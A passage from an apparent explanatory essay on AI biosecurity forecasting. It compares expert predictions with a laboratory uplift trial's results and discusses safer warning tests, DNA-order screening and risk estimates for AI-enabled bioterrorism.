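| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

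This time people expected too much of AI. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off. Superforecasters came closest, but in the 2022 tournament they had expected less of AI than the other group and did worse. A group that generally expects less of AI will score well whenever AI does worse than expected, whether or not the group can tell which tasks are harder.

The forecasts in the two studies appear to reverse the actual order of two milestones, but they don't show that any one person held both views. One group expected AI to match top virologists on a written test only after 2030, and another expected it to more than double novices' success in the laboratory in 2025. The written result came first, and the laboratory result has not come yet. However, different people made the two forecasts, and the second group made theirs after o3's result was public.

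The trial is also weaker evidence of safety than its percentages suggest, because they represent only about five people in one group and four in the other, too few to rule out a modest benefit from AI. The models it tested are now more than a year old. AI has already helped novices a lot with computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with limited training could perform at or above expert level when they used it.

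So far, the virology test seems to have served as a warning before the danger arrived, as intended, but the people who would have to respond were expecting five more years to prepare.

#### Making warnings safer

The most direct protection against an inversion is to test the dangerous task itself, or the closest harmless version. Active Site's trial did this with novices and a harmless virus. The results of such tests can also be used to estimate risk. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates what would follow if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also did well in a study of planning an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. The estimate is very uncertain, but it is based on what people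 can do with AI rather than on a test score.

But a trial with eight weeks of laboratory work, plus recruitment and analysis, is slow when companies release new models every few months. Written tests will remain the only practical check on many models, so it matters how developers choose those tests.

One option is to identify the steps that a dangerous task requires. If nobody can make a certain virus without growing cells, a model can't guide a novice through the whole process until it can guide them through growing cells. But it is hard to be sure that a step is necessary. The experts surveyed in 1973, for example, were wrong about what dictation required.

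Using several warning tasks also helps, if an alarm from any one of them is enough to prompt action. In 2016 respondents got about a third of pairs in the wrong order even when they had placed the tasks at least two years apart. Suppose that each warning task had the same one-in-three chance of arriving after the danger. With three independent tasks, the chance that all of them would be late is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3=\tfrac{1}{27}\approx 4\%$$

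Individually, real warning tasks should do better than one in three, because developers choose them for their connection to the danger, but they are not independent. ChatGPT reached several of the survey's milestones at once, and three written biology tests could all miss the same practical skill. A mix of written tests, computer-based work and laboratory trials should give more protection than three similar tests, though it would also produce more false alarms.

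The format of a test's questions can also change how close AI seems to be to expert performance. On a multiple-choice test of laboratory procedures, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9% in 2025, against 79% for experts. On an open-ended version, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8%, against 54% for experts.

Some protections don't depend on predicting the order correctly. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check their customers and orders now, before any test gives a warning. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. With compulsory screening and better safeguards against tricking AI models into helping, the estimate fell to 0.4%.
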